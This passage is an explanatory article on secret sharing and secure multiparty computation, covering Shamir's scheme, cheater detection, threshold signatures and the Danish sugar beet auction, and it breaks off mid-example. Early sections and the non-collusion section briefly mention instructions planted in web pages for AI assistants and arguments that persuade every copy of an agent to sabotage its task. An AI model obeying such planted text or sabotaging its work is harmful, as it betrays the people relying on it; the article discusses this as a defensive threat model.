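# Secret Sharing and Secure Multiparty Computation as Ways to Keep Any Component from Seeing a Whole Input

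## What it means to split an input among parties

Secret sharing is a cryptographic method for dividing data among several holders so that no group of them below a fixed size learns anything about it. Cryptographers call each holder a *party*, which may be a person, company, server or program, and call the piece it holds its *share*. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), the parties compute an agreed function of the data and learn the result without ever reassembling the data.

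People split data to guard against two dangers. One is that a party will misuse the data it holds. For example, a clerk might sell medical records, or a thief might copy a key from the only machine that stores it. The other is that the data will mislead the party reading it, as a forged invoice, a manipulative argument, or an instruction planted in a web page for an AI assistant might. An input that does harm through what it means to the system processing it is a *semantic attack*. Cryptographers designed secret sharing and MPC to prevent misuse by hiding data from the parties. Protecting a party from a semantic attack is a different problem, because the attack works even if the party has no bad intentions.

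AI researchers became interested in splitting inputs because making more copies of an agent doesn't protect against semantic attacks. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Universality and Security Amplification* that if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage its task, ten copies that read the same argument will all do so. He hoped that a group of copies could instead use a procedure he named meta-execution to break a hostile message into pieces too simple to harm the copies that read them.

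### Sharing one letter

The simplest kind of secret sharing is additive. For example, the owner of the letter n can represent it as 14, its position in the alphabet, and do all arithmetic modulo 31, so that the count returns to 0 after 30. She draws a number from 0 to 30, each equally likely, and gives it to one party. She gives the other party the number that brings the sum to 14. If she draws 22, the other number is 23, because 22 + 23 = 45 and 45 − 31 = 14.

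Either number alone is uniformly random. The owner drew 22 without looking at the letter. The 23 does depend on the letter, but for any given letter, the 31 equally likely draws lead to 31 different second numbers, so each second number has probability 1/31. The party with 23 can work out that a would need a partner share of 9, n a partner share of 22 and z a partner share of 3, but all of these draws were equally likely. The party therefore learns nothing about the letter from its share, however much computing power it has.

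The owner has to draw a fresh number for each letter. If she used 22 for both n and o, the second party would hold 23 and 24 and could tell that the letters are next to each other in the alphabet. *Secret Sharing*, a chapter of Mike Rosulek's textbook *The Joy of Cryptography*, identifies the two-party scheme with the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. One party holds the key and the other holds the ciphertext.

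Cutting a secret into pieces can let each holder learn something about it. Someone with the first half of "nitrogen" has "nitr", and few words in a dictionary begin that way. Rosulek's chapter gives the example of a 500-bit secret cut into five 100-bit pieces. If the secret is either all zeros or all ones, any one piece reveals which. The formal definition of secret sharing rules this out by requiring that, for any two possible secrets and any group of parties too small to recover the secret, the group's shares have the same probability distribution whichever of the two the owner shared.

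Asharov's lecture slides *Threshold Secret Sharing* compare two ways to split a 128-bit key among four parties. If each party gets 32 bits of the key, three of them together hold 96 bits and have only 2³² candidates left to try, about four billion, which a computer can do easily. The alternative is to make three shares random 128-bit numbers and the fourth the key minus their sum, modulo 2¹²⁸. Any three parties then know no more about the key than an outsider does, but each party has to store a share as long as the key.

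Two numbers describe schemes of this kind: k, the number of shares needed to recover the secret, and t, the largest number of corrupted parties the scheme tolerates. For the letter n, k is 2 and t is 1. Additive sharing needs every share, so losing one makes the secret unrecoverable. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) removed this weakness by using points on a random polynomial as shares.

### The millionaires' problem

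Storing a secret in pieces is of limited use if the parties must reassemble it whenever they want to use it. In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. He treated this as a special case of a general problem in which any number of people each hold a private value and want to compute a function of all the values.

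In one of his solutions, Alice has i millions and Bob has j millions, where i and j are between 1 and 10. Alice also has a function E that anyone can apply and its inverse D, which only she can compute.

1. Bob picks a large random number x, computes k = E(x) (this k is just a number, unrelated to the k shares above), and sends Alice k − j + 1.
2. Alice applies D to ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one she received. The j-th result is x, because the j-th number is k. She cannot tell which of the ten it is.
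3. She reduces the ten results modulo a random prime p, picking p so that no two of them are equal or adjacent. She leaves the first i as they are, adds 1 to each of the others, and sends Bob the list together with p.
4. Bob looks at the j-th entry. If it equals x modulo p, Alice left it alone, so i is at least j. Otherwise i is smaller than j. He tells Alice the answer.

Alice learns only the answer, because each of the ten positions was equally likely to be Bob's. Bob recognises one entry and cannot tell whether Alice has added 1 to any of the others. But this guarantee is weaker than the one against the party with the number 23. If Bob could find a number that E turns into, say, the ninth number in Alice's series, he could check the ninth entry too and learn whether she has at least 9 million. The protocol therefore relies on the assumption that E is computationally hard to invert.

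The list also needs an entry for every possible fortune, which makes the method impractical for large ranges. Yao showed that other protocols avoid this problem. For a function with a yes-or-no answer, the traffic need grow only in proportion to the size of a logical circuit that computes the function.

Many later protocols compute on shares directly, using additions and multiplications, which together are enough to build any function. Suppose two parties, working modulo 31, hold 22 and 23 as shares of 14, and 9 and 25 as shares of 3. To add the two secrets, each party adds its own two numbers. The first gets 0 and the second gets 17, which are shares of the correct sum, 17, and neither party has sent a message. To multiply the secrets, the parties have to exchange masked messages, because the product (22 + 23) × (9 + 25) contains the terms 22 × 25 and 23 × 9, and each of those needs a number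 from both parties.

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) has been used in practice. In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used it to compute pay statistics for 166,705 employees of 114 companies, which would not hand over their raw data. Lindell (2020) gives this example in *Secure Multiparty Computation (MPC)*, a survey of the field that also sets out the standard definitions.

### Comparison with a trusted party

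Lindell gives two reasons not to define the security of such a protocol by listing the properties it should have. The list may leave out something that a particular application needs, and it should be easy to see that a definition rules out every possible attack.

Cryptographers judge a protocol's security by comparing it with an imagined arrangement in which there is someone every party can trust and nobody can corrupt. Each party privately gives this person its input, and she computes the function and returns to each party only its own output. The protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more in it than in the imagined arrangement. More exactly, for every attacker on the real protocol, there must be an attacker in the imagined arrangement such that the attacker's results and the honest parties' inputs and outputs have essentially the same joint distribution in both.

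This definition implies privacy. With the trusted party, an attacker sees only the inputs and outputs of the parties it controls. If the messages of the real protocol let it work out anything more, no attacker in the imagined arrangement could do the same, and the protocol would fail the definition. The definition also implies correctness. The trusted party always computes the right function and gives the honest parties the right results, so they must also get the right results in the real protocol.

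The definition also yields properties that a list might have missed. In the ideal arrangement, everyone hands in an input before anyone sees an output, so no bidder in an auction can base a bid on a rival's. Privacy alone would not ensure this because, as Lindell points out, some encryption schemes let a person turn an encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without being able to read either. Many protocols give up one part of the ideal and offer only *security with abort*, under which an attacker may collect its own output and then stop the protocol before the honest parties get theirs.

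The guarantee does not limit what the output reveals or ensure that the inputs are truthful. Two people who compute the average of their salaries can each work out what the other earns. Each party can also choose any input, because the trusted party accepts whatever it receives. Yao had already seen that no protocol can keep Alice from acting as if her number were a different one, and that a protocol can at most make this the only way she can cheat. In Lindell's example, someone who wants to win a comparison of salaries enters the highest possible figure and then follows every rule. If the application needs truthful inputs, the designers can require a signature on each input and check it inside the computation, which may add considerable overhead.

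This freedom matters a great deal for semantic attacks. If a party submits a manipulative paragraph, the trusted party applies the agreed function to it and returns the result, and a perfectly secure protocol does the same. Whether the result does harm depends on the function, and the definition places no requirements on that function.

### Semi-honest and malicious parties

The strength of a guarantee depends on what the corrupted parties may do. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. A *malicious* party may also deviate from the protocol in any way. Lindell considers the semi-honest model rather weak and often insufficient today, although a protocol secure in that model does prevent inadvertent leaks.

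The letter n illustrates the difference between semi-honest and malicious parties. A semi-honest party with the share 23 learns nothing about the letter from it. A malicious party can submit 24 instead when the letter is recovered. The sum is then 46, which is 15 modulo 31, and everyone reads o. The malicious party has shifted the letter by one place without knowing what it was, and plain additive sharing has no way to detect the change. In Yao's protocol, Bob can cheat by telling Alice the wrong answer in the last step. Yao proposed further protocols in which such cheating succeeds only with a very small probability, but they require more communication.

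A model between the two assumes *covert* parties, who may cheat but have a set probability of being caught. It suits cases where being caught would harm a party more than cheating would benefit it.

### Non-collusion

Anyone who combines 22 and 23 recovers the letter, 14, without breaking any code. *Non-collusion* is the assumption that no more than t parties pool what they know or act together, and every scheme in which the shares determine the secret needs it. *Silent Guardians* (2026), on two servers that jointly evaluate a decision tree, calls the assumption inherent in the two-server case because the two shares together must reveal the whole secret, though neither may reveal anything alone.

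General MPC has similar thresholds. According to Lindell, parties can compute any function securely against malicious attackers, with a guarantee that everyone gets an output, as long as fewer than a third of them are corrupted. The limit rises to just under half if they also have a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message. If half or more are corrupted, protocols still exist, but they can't guarantee that the honest parties receive their outputs. These thresholds count all the parties controlled by a single attacker, so parties that collude count as corrupted. A proof of security against t corrupted parties does not cover t + 1.

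Evidence that real parties will stay apart has to come from outside the mathematics. *MORSE* (2024), which describes a scheme for two cloud servers, relies on commercial interest. If one provider reveals its shares to the other, it gives a competitor proof of a data leak, and the competitor can invoke privacy law and take over its customers. This is plausible when the competitor gains more from exposing the leak than from the data. If the data is worth more, both providers benefit from keeping quiet, and the data's owner may never notice. Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026) observe that classical secret sharing has no way to hold parties accountable for selling their shares. They work on traceable schemes, which aim to identify the sellers by testing the device a buyer uses to recover the secret.

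*Silent Guardians* suggests a more practical precaution, which is for the model's owner to rent the two servers from different cloud companies without telling either about the other. This is possible because the servers never need to exchange messages. It makes collusion harder to arrange, but one intruder could still take both shares by exploiting a flaw in software that both servers run.

Copies of a single AI agent are an extreme case of parties that can fail together. Christiano distinguishes an agent that misbehaves by chance, perhaps one day in a million, from one that misbehaves whenever it reads a certain message. If chance failures are independent, two given copies fail on the same day only once in a trillion days, so a protocol that tolerates one corrupted party gives real protection. But a message that makes one copy misbehave does the same to every other copy that reads it. If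 they all read it, the number of corrupted parties exceeds any threshold below the total, even if the copies never communicate.

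## Shamir's scheme: a key that no small group can read

Additive sharing needs every share to recover the secret, which makes it awkward for a secret that people use every day. Shamir gave the example of a company that signs all its cheques with one secret digital key. If every executive has a copy, any of them can misuse it, but if signing takes all of them, one absence stops every payment. Because companies often require three signatures on a cheque, Shamir wanted to divide the key so that any three executives could use it and any two together would learn nothing about it.

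Shamir introduced the problem with a puzzle from a combinatorics textbook. Eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it and no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of them can open, and each of the other six scientists needs a key to that lock. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries 252 keys. His scheme replaces the keys with one number per person.

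George Blakley published a different solution in the same year, 1979. *The Detection of Cheaters in Threshold Schemes* (Brickell and Stinson, 1990) credits him and Shamir with independent discoveries. Blakley's scheme is geometric. When three holders are needed to recover the secret, each gets a plane through a secret point in space. Three of these planes meet only at that point, but two meet in a line, and the point could be anywhere on it. Brickell and Stinson describe a version in which the shares are points on a secret plane, and the secret is the point where this plane crosses a public line. Each share then has three coordinates, while a share in Shamir's scheme is a single number no longer than the secret.

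### Sharing a key among five holders

Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. In general, k points with different x-coordinates determine exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1 or less. Shamir hid the secret in such a polynomial. The *dealer*, who splits the secret, chooses a prime p larger than both the secret and the number of holders, n, and does all arithmetic modulo p. She then takes three steps.

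1. She makes the secret the constant term of a polynomial q, so that q(0) is the secret.
2. She draws the other k − 1 coefficients at random from 0 to p − 1, each value equally likely.
3. She gives holder 1 the value q(1), holder 2 the value q(2), and so on.

Suppose the key is 12, p is 31, and any three of five holders should be able to recover the key. The dealer draws the coefficients 5 and 7, so q(x) = 12 + 5x + 7x².

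| Holder | q(x) in ordinary arithmetic | Share (modulo 31) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 50 | 19 |
| 3 | 90 | 28 |
| 4 | 144 | 20 |
| 5 | 212 | 26 |

To recover the key, three holders multiply their shares by fixed weights and add the results. The weights depend on which holders take part, but not on their shares. For holders 1, 3 and 5, the first weight is 3/(3 − 1) × 5/(5 − 1), or 15/8. Dividing by 8 modulo 31 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 8 × 4 = 32, which is 1 modulo 31. The weight is therefore 15 × 4 = 60, which is 29 modulo 31. The same calculation gives 22 for holder 3 and 12 for holder 5. The weighted sum is 29 × 24 + 22 × 28 + 12 × 26 = 1,624, which is 12 modulo 31.

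### Why two shares reveal nothing

If holders 1 and 3 pool their shares, they can work out their part of the sum, 29 × 24 + 22 × 28, which is 10 modulo 31. They then know that the key is 10 + 12s modulo 31, where s is the share of holder 5. If s is 26, the key is 12. If s is 8, the key is 13, and the polynomial is 13 + 14x + 28x², which also gives holders 1 and 3 the shares 24 and 28. As s runs from 0 to 30, the formula produces each of the 31 possible keys exactly once.

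Secrecy also requires that the two shares make no key more likely than it was before. LibreTexts' *Shamir Secret Sharing*, another part of Rosulek's textbook, proves that for any secret and any group of m holders with m smaller than k, every possible combination of the group's shares has the same probability, 1/pᵐ. The proof counts polynomials. A polynomial of degree k − 1 or less has k coefficients, and each point it must pass through divides the number of candidates by p. The dealer picks at random from the pᵏ⁻¹ polynomials whose value at zero is the secret. Of these, pᵏ⁻¹⁻ᵐ give the group a particular combination of shares, so the probability of that combination is pᵏ⁻¹⁻ᵐ/pᵏ⁻¹ = 1/pᵐ, whatever the secret is.

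In the example, 961 polynomials have the value 12 at zero, and each of the 961 possible pairs of shares that two holders can receive comes from exactly one of them. The same is true for key 13 and every other key, so a pair of shares is no evidence for one key over another.

Shamir argued that all keys remain equally likely, which assumes that they were equally likely at the start. Tompa and Woll (1988) pointed out in *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* that the counting argument doesn't need this assumption. If holders 1 and 3 already have reason to think the key is 12, their shares make that suspicion neither stronger nor weaker.

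The proof depends on the dealer drawing the coefficients properly, with zero as a possible value. Suppose she rejected 0 as the coefficient of x² to guarantee a parabola. Holders 1 and 3 could then rule out 22 as the key, because the straight line through their shares has the value 22 at x = 0.

### Balancing loss against exposure

The dealer chooses k and n to balance the risk of losing the key against the risk of exposing it. If k is 1, each holder has a full copy, which protects against loss but lets a thief get the key from any one holder. If k equals n, as in additive sharing, a thief needs every share, but losing any one share makes the key unrecoverable. Shamir proposed n = 2k − 1 for storing keys, which gives five holders when k is 3. If a fire then destroys two shares and a thief copies two of the remaining three, the owner can still recover the key and the thief learns nothing about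 it. Any three holders can block the use of the key by refusing to take part.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research set k equal to n for its 2025 election and lost the result, as Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Three trustees each held part of the material for decrypting the votes, and decryption required all three parts. One trustee permanently lost his private key, so nobody could decrypt the result. The voting system did not use Shamir's polynomials, but it involved the same choice of threshold. The association decided to repeat the election with a threshold of two out of three, which follows Shamir's rule for k = 2. The new threshold allows for one lost key, but it also lets two trustees decrypt votes together, which the original threshold prevented. A threshold of three out of four would have allowed for one lost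 key and still prevented two trustees from decrypting votes.

If a key is kept for years, a thief can collect three shares by stealing one a year. Shamir proposed that the dealer replace the shares from time to time, using a new polynomial for the same key. If she replaces q with 12 + 9x + 2x², holder 5's share changes from 26 to 14. A thief who combines this 14 with the old shares of holders 1 and 3 gets 23, which is unrelated to the key. Replacement only helps if the holders destroy their old shares, because three old shares still recover the key.

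### A holder that changes its share

Shamir's scheme is as vulnerable to false shares as additive sharing is. If holder 5 adds 1 to its share and submits 27 when holders 1, 3 and 5 recover the key, the result rises by 12, because that share has a weight of 12. All three holders then recover 24 instead of the correct key, 12.

Holder 5 can choose the size of the shift. Its weight is 12, and 12 × 13 is 1 modulo 31, so adding 13 to its share raises the result by 1, and adding 26 raises it by 2. It only has to know which other holders are taking part, since this determines its weight. The company will notice if a signing key has been altered, because its signatures will stop working, but an altered payment or vote count may look as plausible as the true one.

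Tompa and Woll described this attack and noticed that it also gives the cheater the true key. When the group announces 24, holder 5 subtracts the 12 it added and recovers the key, while the two honest holders have a false one. They also showed that using a much larger prime and accepting only a small range of results does not reliably prevent cheating. An arbitrary change would probably put the secret outside the range, but a cheater can lower it by exactly 1, which keeps it within the range unless the secret was 0.

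Their own repair is to evaluate the polynomial at random positions instead of at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and tell each holder only its own position. The cheaters then don't know the honest holder's weight, so they can't predict how a false share will change the result. If there are 31 acceptable secrets and k is 3, a prime above 60,003 keeps the chance of an undetected false secret below one in a thousand. This holds even if the cheaters have unlimited computing power and know the polynomial.

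An honest holder who detects cheating still doesn't get the secret, while the cheaters do. Tompa and Woll therefore had the dealer hide the secret at a random place in a sequence of dummy values and share every item separately. The holders recover the items one at a time and stop at the first that isn't a dummy. To profit, cheaters have to submit false shares in the round that recovers the secret, but they don't know which round that is. Keeping their chance of success below 1% takes a sequence of just over 100 items, so the dealer has to share over 100 values instead of one.

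### Correcting false shares

Holders can also use extra shares to detect the error. Suppose holder 4 joins holders 1, 3 and 5, and holder 5 again submits 27. No polynomial of degree 2 or less passes through all four points, so the group knows something is wrong. But the group can't tell which share to discard, because any three of the points fit such a polynomial.

With all five shares, the group can recover 12 and tell that holder 5's share is false. The points from holders 1 to 4 lie on q. Any polynomial of degree 2 or less that passes through four of the five points must pass through at least three true points, and three true points determine q, so that polynomial must be q.

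In general, k + 2e shares are enough to recover the secret when up to e of them are false. Brickell and Stinson attribute this result to Robert McEliece and Dilip Sarwate, whose *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* connected Shamir's scheme to a family of error-correcting codes. Decoding methods for those codes find the right polynomial without trying every group of shares.

With k = 3, five holders can still recover the secret if two shares are missing, but they can correct only one false share. Suppose holder 4 adds 1 to its share and holder 5 adds 13. The five submitted shares are then 24, 19, 28, 21 and 8. The shares of holders 1, 3, 4 and 5 lie on 13 + 14x + 28x², so the decoder returns the wrong secret, 13, and rejects holder 2's honest share. Correcting two false shares would take seven holders.

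*Essentially Optimal Robust Secret Sharing* describes the limits on recovering a secret when all holders submit shares but some holders are corrupted. No scheme can guarantee recovery if half or more of the holders are corrupted. If at least a third but less than half are corrupted, recovery is possible, but every scheme has some chance of failure.

Schemes that go beyond plain polynomials give the holders extra data for checking one another. In Brickell and Stinson's scheme, each holder can test the shares the others submit and identify a liar with high probability, even if all the others collude. The extra data slightly weakens secrecy, because a group one short of the threshold can rule out a few possible keys, but this loss is negligible when the field is large enough.

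### Catching a dishonest dealer

All these repairs assume that the dealer is honest. A dishonest dealer can give holder 5 the share 27 from the start. Holders 1, 2 and 3 will then recover 12, while holders 1, 3 and 5 recover 24, and no holder can tell from its own share that anything is wrong. *Verifiable secret sharing* lets the holders check that their shares belong to a single polynomial without revealing the shares.

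Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, gave an efficient method in which the holders don't have to talk to one another. The dealer publishes a disguised version of each coefficient, using an operation that is easy to carry out and hard to reverse. In the example, she can raise 13 to the power of each coefficient, modulo 311. The powers of 13 repeat after 31 steps, so the exponents follow the same arithmetic as the shares. She publishes

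- 13¹² = 146 for the key,
- 13⁵ = 270 for the coefficient of x,
- 13⁷ = 224 for the coefficient of x².

Holder 2's share should be 12 + 5 × 2 + 7 × 4. To check this, the holder computes 146 × 270² × 224⁴, which is 49 modulo 311, and compares it with 13 raised to the power of its share, also modulo 311. If the share is 19, the result is also 49. If the dealer had given it 20, the result would be 15, and the holder would know that the share was false. Anyone can use the published numbers to run the same test on a share that a holder submits at recovery, and so detect tampering.

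The published numbers weaken the secrecy. Anyone can raise 13 to each of the 31 possible keys and see which one gives 146. With a large random key and numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the key, but the secrecy now depends on a computational assumption. If the secret is a vote or a salary, with few possible values, an outsider can still test them all.

Pedersen (1991), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, restored the original secrecy by having the dealer mask each published number with a second random value. Groups smaller than k learn nothing, however much computing power they have. The check that shares are consistent now depends on the computational assumption instead, because a dealer who could reverse the operation could hand out inconsistent shares that pass the test. Each holder stores two numbers instead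 of one. Distributing and checking the shares takes about 2k modular multiplications per bit of the secret, or six when k is 3.

Neither scheme can detect a dealer who shares the wrong secret. If she shares 13 when the company's key is 12, all five shares can lie on one polynomial and pass every test.

### Signing without assembling the key

In Shamir's company example, only the dealer and the signing device ever hold the whole key. The dealer has it when she creates the shares, and the device has it whenever three executives insert their cards. The device destroys its copy after each signature, but an intruder who controls the device while it holds the key can keep the key and forge signatures from then on.

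Pedersen also showed how to do without the dealer. Each holder picks a random number and uses verifiable secret sharing to split it among all the holders. Each holder then adds up the shares it has received. These sums are shares of a key equal to the total of all the random numbers, and no holder knows that total.

A *threshold signature* removes the second danger by letting k holders sign a message without recovering the key. *Distributed Provers and Verifiable Secret Sharing Based on the Discrete Logarithm Problem* (Pedersen, 1992) described schemes in which the holders can use a shared key repeatedly, because using it doesn't compromise their parts. The method is easiest to follow with Schnorr signatures, because their formula uses only addition and multiplication by public numbers. The signer picks a random number r, computes a public number c from the message and a disguised version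 of r, and publishes r + c × key.

The key 12 gives the public key 146, the number the dealer published in Feldman's scheme. Holders 1, 3 and 5 multiply their shares by their weights and get 14, 27 and 2, which add up to 12 modulo 31. They sign as follows.

1. They draw random numbers, say 9, 20 and 6, which add up to 4 modulo 31. Each publishes 13 raised to the power of its number, and the product of these is 13⁴ = 260.
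2. They compute c by applying a public scrambling function to 260 and the message. Suppose c is 5.
3. Each adds c times its weighted share to its random number. The results are 17, 0 and 16, which add up to 2 modulo 31.

The signature is the pair (260, 2). Anyone can check it by computing 13² and 260 × 146⁵, which both equal 169 modulo 311. The random numbers mask the holders' contributions, and the key, 12, never appears in the process.

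This simplified version lacks a defence that real systems need. RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, adds protection against forgery attacks that worked on earlier protocols of this kind. FROST takes two rounds of messages and assumes that an attacker controls fewer than the threshold number of signers.

Shamir's scheme protects the key, but the signers still read the message. If three honest executives believe the same forged invoice, they will produce a valid signature on the cheque, and the attacker never needs to see a share.

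Other signature formulas are harder to divide. ECDSA, a widely used standard, multiplies the key by a secret random value, and multiplying shared numbers takes extra messages. Most recent protocols for ECDSA allow for a corrupted majority. Katz and Urban (2025), in *Honest-Majority Threshold ECDSA with Batch Generation of Key-Independent Presignatures*, designed a protocol that assumes an honest majority. It is meant for networks in which a fixed set of servers holds shares of many users' keys, where they argue that this assumption can be reasonable and has several advantages.

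The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started collecting designs for public analysis. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, ask for schemes whose outputs are interchangeable with those of the ordinary version, so software that checks signatures needs no changes. Submitters must prove their schemes secure against malicious parties. The call is not a standard, and the analysis may lead only to recommendations. According to NIST, teams submitted 60 preview papers over three rounds in 2026, including proposals for FROST, for ECDSA and for ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines for full submissions after the third round of talks, scheduled for 30 September to 13 October 2026.

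## The Danish sugar beet auction: computing on bids nobody sees

In January 2008, Danish sugar beet farmers traded production contracts in a nationwide auction that used secret sharing. Three organisations computed the market price without any of them seeing the bids. This was a much larger computation than a threshold signature, which applies one formula to one shared key. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes the system they built, which was to the best of their knowledge the first large-scale practical use of MPC.

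Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beets, each under a contract to deliver a certain amount to Danisco, Denmark's only processor. When the EU drastically cut its support for beet production, contracts needed to move to the farmers who could grow beets most profitably. Until then, farmers had rarely traded contracts, and mostly in private deals.

A national exchange needed an auctioneer, and every candidate had a drawback. Bids reveal a farmer's productivity and finances. Danisco was renegotiating the contracts, and as auctioneer it could have used this information against the farmers. Even the fear of this could have changed how they bid. But the farmers couldn't leave Danisco out, because it administered the quantities in the contracts and held some contracts as security for farmers' debts. A consultancy would have been expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on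 its security policy.

The organisers divided the auctioneer's job among three servers. Danisco ran one, the growers' association DKS another, and SIMAP, the research project behind the system, the third. They used Shamir's scheme with k = 2 and t = 1, so one server's shares revealed nothing about a bid, but any two servers could have recovered every bid. The farmers therefore relied on DKS and the researchers not to collude with Danisco. DKS had a good reason not to, since it represented the farmers, whose bids Danisco could have exploited.

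The organisers also considered a method borrowed from electronic voting that required less computation. One party would shuffle the encrypted bids and pass them on without names, and a second party would decrypt them and compute the price. But the second party would see how much farmers were willing to trade at every price, and a monopolist can use that information even without knowing who placed which bid.

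### Finding the clearing price

In a double auction, both buyers and sellers submit bids. Each bid in the Danish auction listed a quantity for each of 4,000 possible prices. A buyer's quantities never rise as the price goes up, and a seller's never fall. Farmers only had to enter the prices at which their quantity changed.

The auctioneer adds up demand and supply at each price and looks for the *market clearing price*, at which the two are equal. Farmers then trade at that price, in the quantities they listed for it. An exact match may not exist, because quantities come in fixed units. In an example from *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* in ERCIM News, the closest match is at 199 Danish kroner, where buyers want 2,349 tons and sellers offer about 2,057.

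The servers used binary search to find the clearing price among the 4,000 possible prices. They first compared total demand with total supply at the middle price. If demand was greater, the clearing price was in the upper half, and otherwise it was in the lower half. They then repeated this with the remaining half until they found the price. This takes about 12 comparisons, because 2¹² is 4,096. The servers could safely see the result of each comparison, since anyone who knows the final price can work out those results.

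The auction therefore needed two operations on shared numbers: addition for the totals and comparison for the search. Comparison in turn requires multiplication.

### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

Suppose one farmer wants to buy 5 tons at a certain price and another wants to buy 4. Their computers share these quantities modulo 31, using the polynomials 5 + 3x and 4 + 2x. Each server then adds or multiplies its two shares.

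| | Polynomial | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quantity | 5 + 3x | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Second quantity | 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum | 9 + 5x | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| Product | 20 + 22x + 6x² | 17 | 26 | 16 |

The sums are shares of 9, and the servers computed them without sending a message. The same works for any number of farmers, so each server can total its shares of all the bids by itself. Multiplying a shared number by a public constant also requires no messages.

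The products lie on a polynomial whose value at zero is 20, the right answer. But multiplying two straight lines gives a parabola, so recovering the answer takes three shares instead of two. The weights for servers 1, 2 and 3 are 3, −3 and 1, so the weighted sum is 3 × 17 − 3 × 26 + 16 = −11, which equals 20 modulo 31.

If the servers kept these products as their shares, they couldn't multiply by another shared number. The result would be a polynomial of degree 3, which takes four shares to determine, and there are only three servers.

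The parabola also contains information about the two quantities, because it is the product of their polynomials. If the servers published 17, 26 and 16, server 1 could factor the parabola and use its own shares, 8 and 6, to work out that the quantities are either 5 and 4 or 26 and 27. If it knew only that the product was 20, there would be 30 possible pairs.

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, solved both problems by replacing the product polynomial with a random one that has the original degree and the same value at zero. They added random polynomials to the product, then applied a fixed matrix to the shares. The Danish protocol achieves the same result by having each server treat its product as a new secret and share it using a fresh random line. Each server then multiplies the three new shares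 it holds by 3, −3 and 1 and adds the results.

| Secret | Fresh polynomial | Server 1 gets | Server 2 gets | Server 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, from server 1 | 17 + 4x | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| 26, from server 2 | 26 + 9x | 4 | 13 | 22 |
| 16, from server 3 | 16 + 2x | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Weighted sum | 20 + 18x | 7 | 25 | 12 |

The new shares 7, 25 and 12 lie on a straight line, so two servers can again recover 20, and the servers can use these shares in another multiplication. Because the weights are public constants, the servers can do the calculation that turns 17, 26 and 16 into 20 on shares of those numbers. Each server sends one number to each of the other two, so a multiplication takes six messages.

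Protecting a secret against t corrupted parties takes a polynomial of degree t. The product of two such polynomials has degree 2t, so determining it takes 2t + 1 shares. With t = 1, that means three servers. Servers 1 and 2 alone would hold the products 17 and 26, and for every possible answer there is a parabola through those two points.

A better protocol can't remove this limit. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that some functions have no private protocol if half the parties may pool what they know, even when everyone follows the rules. For example, two people who each hold a 0 or a 1 can't find out whether at least one of them holds a 1 without leaking more than the answer. Their proof assumes attackers with unlimited computing power. Yao's solution to the millionaires' problem works for two parties because it relies on a function that is hard to invert.

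### Comparing supply with demand

A share reveals nothing about the secret's size, so the servers can't compare two secret numbers by looking at their shares. To compare them, the servers have to compute a binary digit of a number that none of them may see.

A small example with numbers from 0 to 7 and a prime well above 31 shows the method. Suppose demand is 5 and supply is 4. The servers compute shares of 8 + 5 − 4, which is 9. The result is 8 or more whenever demand is at least as large as supply, so its binary digit in the eights place is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The protocol must reveal this digit to the servers without revealing the 9, which would show the gap between demand and supply.

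1. They generate a random number that none of them knows, in the form of shared binary digits. Suppose it is 22, or 010110 in binary.
2. They compute shares of 64 + 9 − 22 and recover the result, 51, or 110011 in binary.
3. They add 22 back to 51 column by column, using the public digits of 51 and the shared digits of 22. The total is 73, which is 64 + 9, so it has the same digit in the eights place as 9. Both numbers have a 0 there, but their last three digits stand for 3 and 6, which add up to 9 and carry a 1 into the eights place. The digit is therefore 1.

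The servers compute the carries on shares and recover only the final digit. In the real auction, quantities had up to 32 binary digits. The random number was about 30 digits longer, so the number the servers recovered in step 2 revealed almost nothing.

Each comparison used more than 60 shared random digits, and making each digit takes a multiplication. To make one, the servers add up random contributions to get shares of an unknown number, multiply it by itself and recover the square. For example, if they work modulo 31 and the square is 18, the number is either 7 or 24, and no server knows which. They divide their shares by 7 to get shares of 1 or −1, then convert these to shares of 1 or 0.

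An addition takes no messages, but a comparison took Bogetoft and colleagues nearly 20 rounds of messages, and an earlier method needed more than 100. They reduced their number of rounds to below 10 by using a different number system for the binary digits, in which part of the work can be done without messages.

Because comparisons are so slow, it helped that the auction needed only about 12 of them, however many farmers took part. In an ordinary highest-bidder auction, the number of comparisons grows with the number of bidders.

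### Running the auction

Farmers entered their bids on a website, in a small program that ran on their own computers. The program split each quantity into three secret shares and encrypted them, so the web server stored bids it couldn't read. Sending three encrypted shares for each of 4,000 quantities would have made a large upload, so the organisers designed a method in which the program sent only one masked number per quantity, together with three short keys for generating the masks. Each server could read two of the keys.

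For example, the program can hide the quantity 5 by adding the masks 30, 6 and 3, which gives 13 modulo 31. The servers turn this 13 into Shamir shares as follows.

- Server 1 doesn't know the first mask. It subtracts half of 6 and two thirds of 3, which leaves 8.
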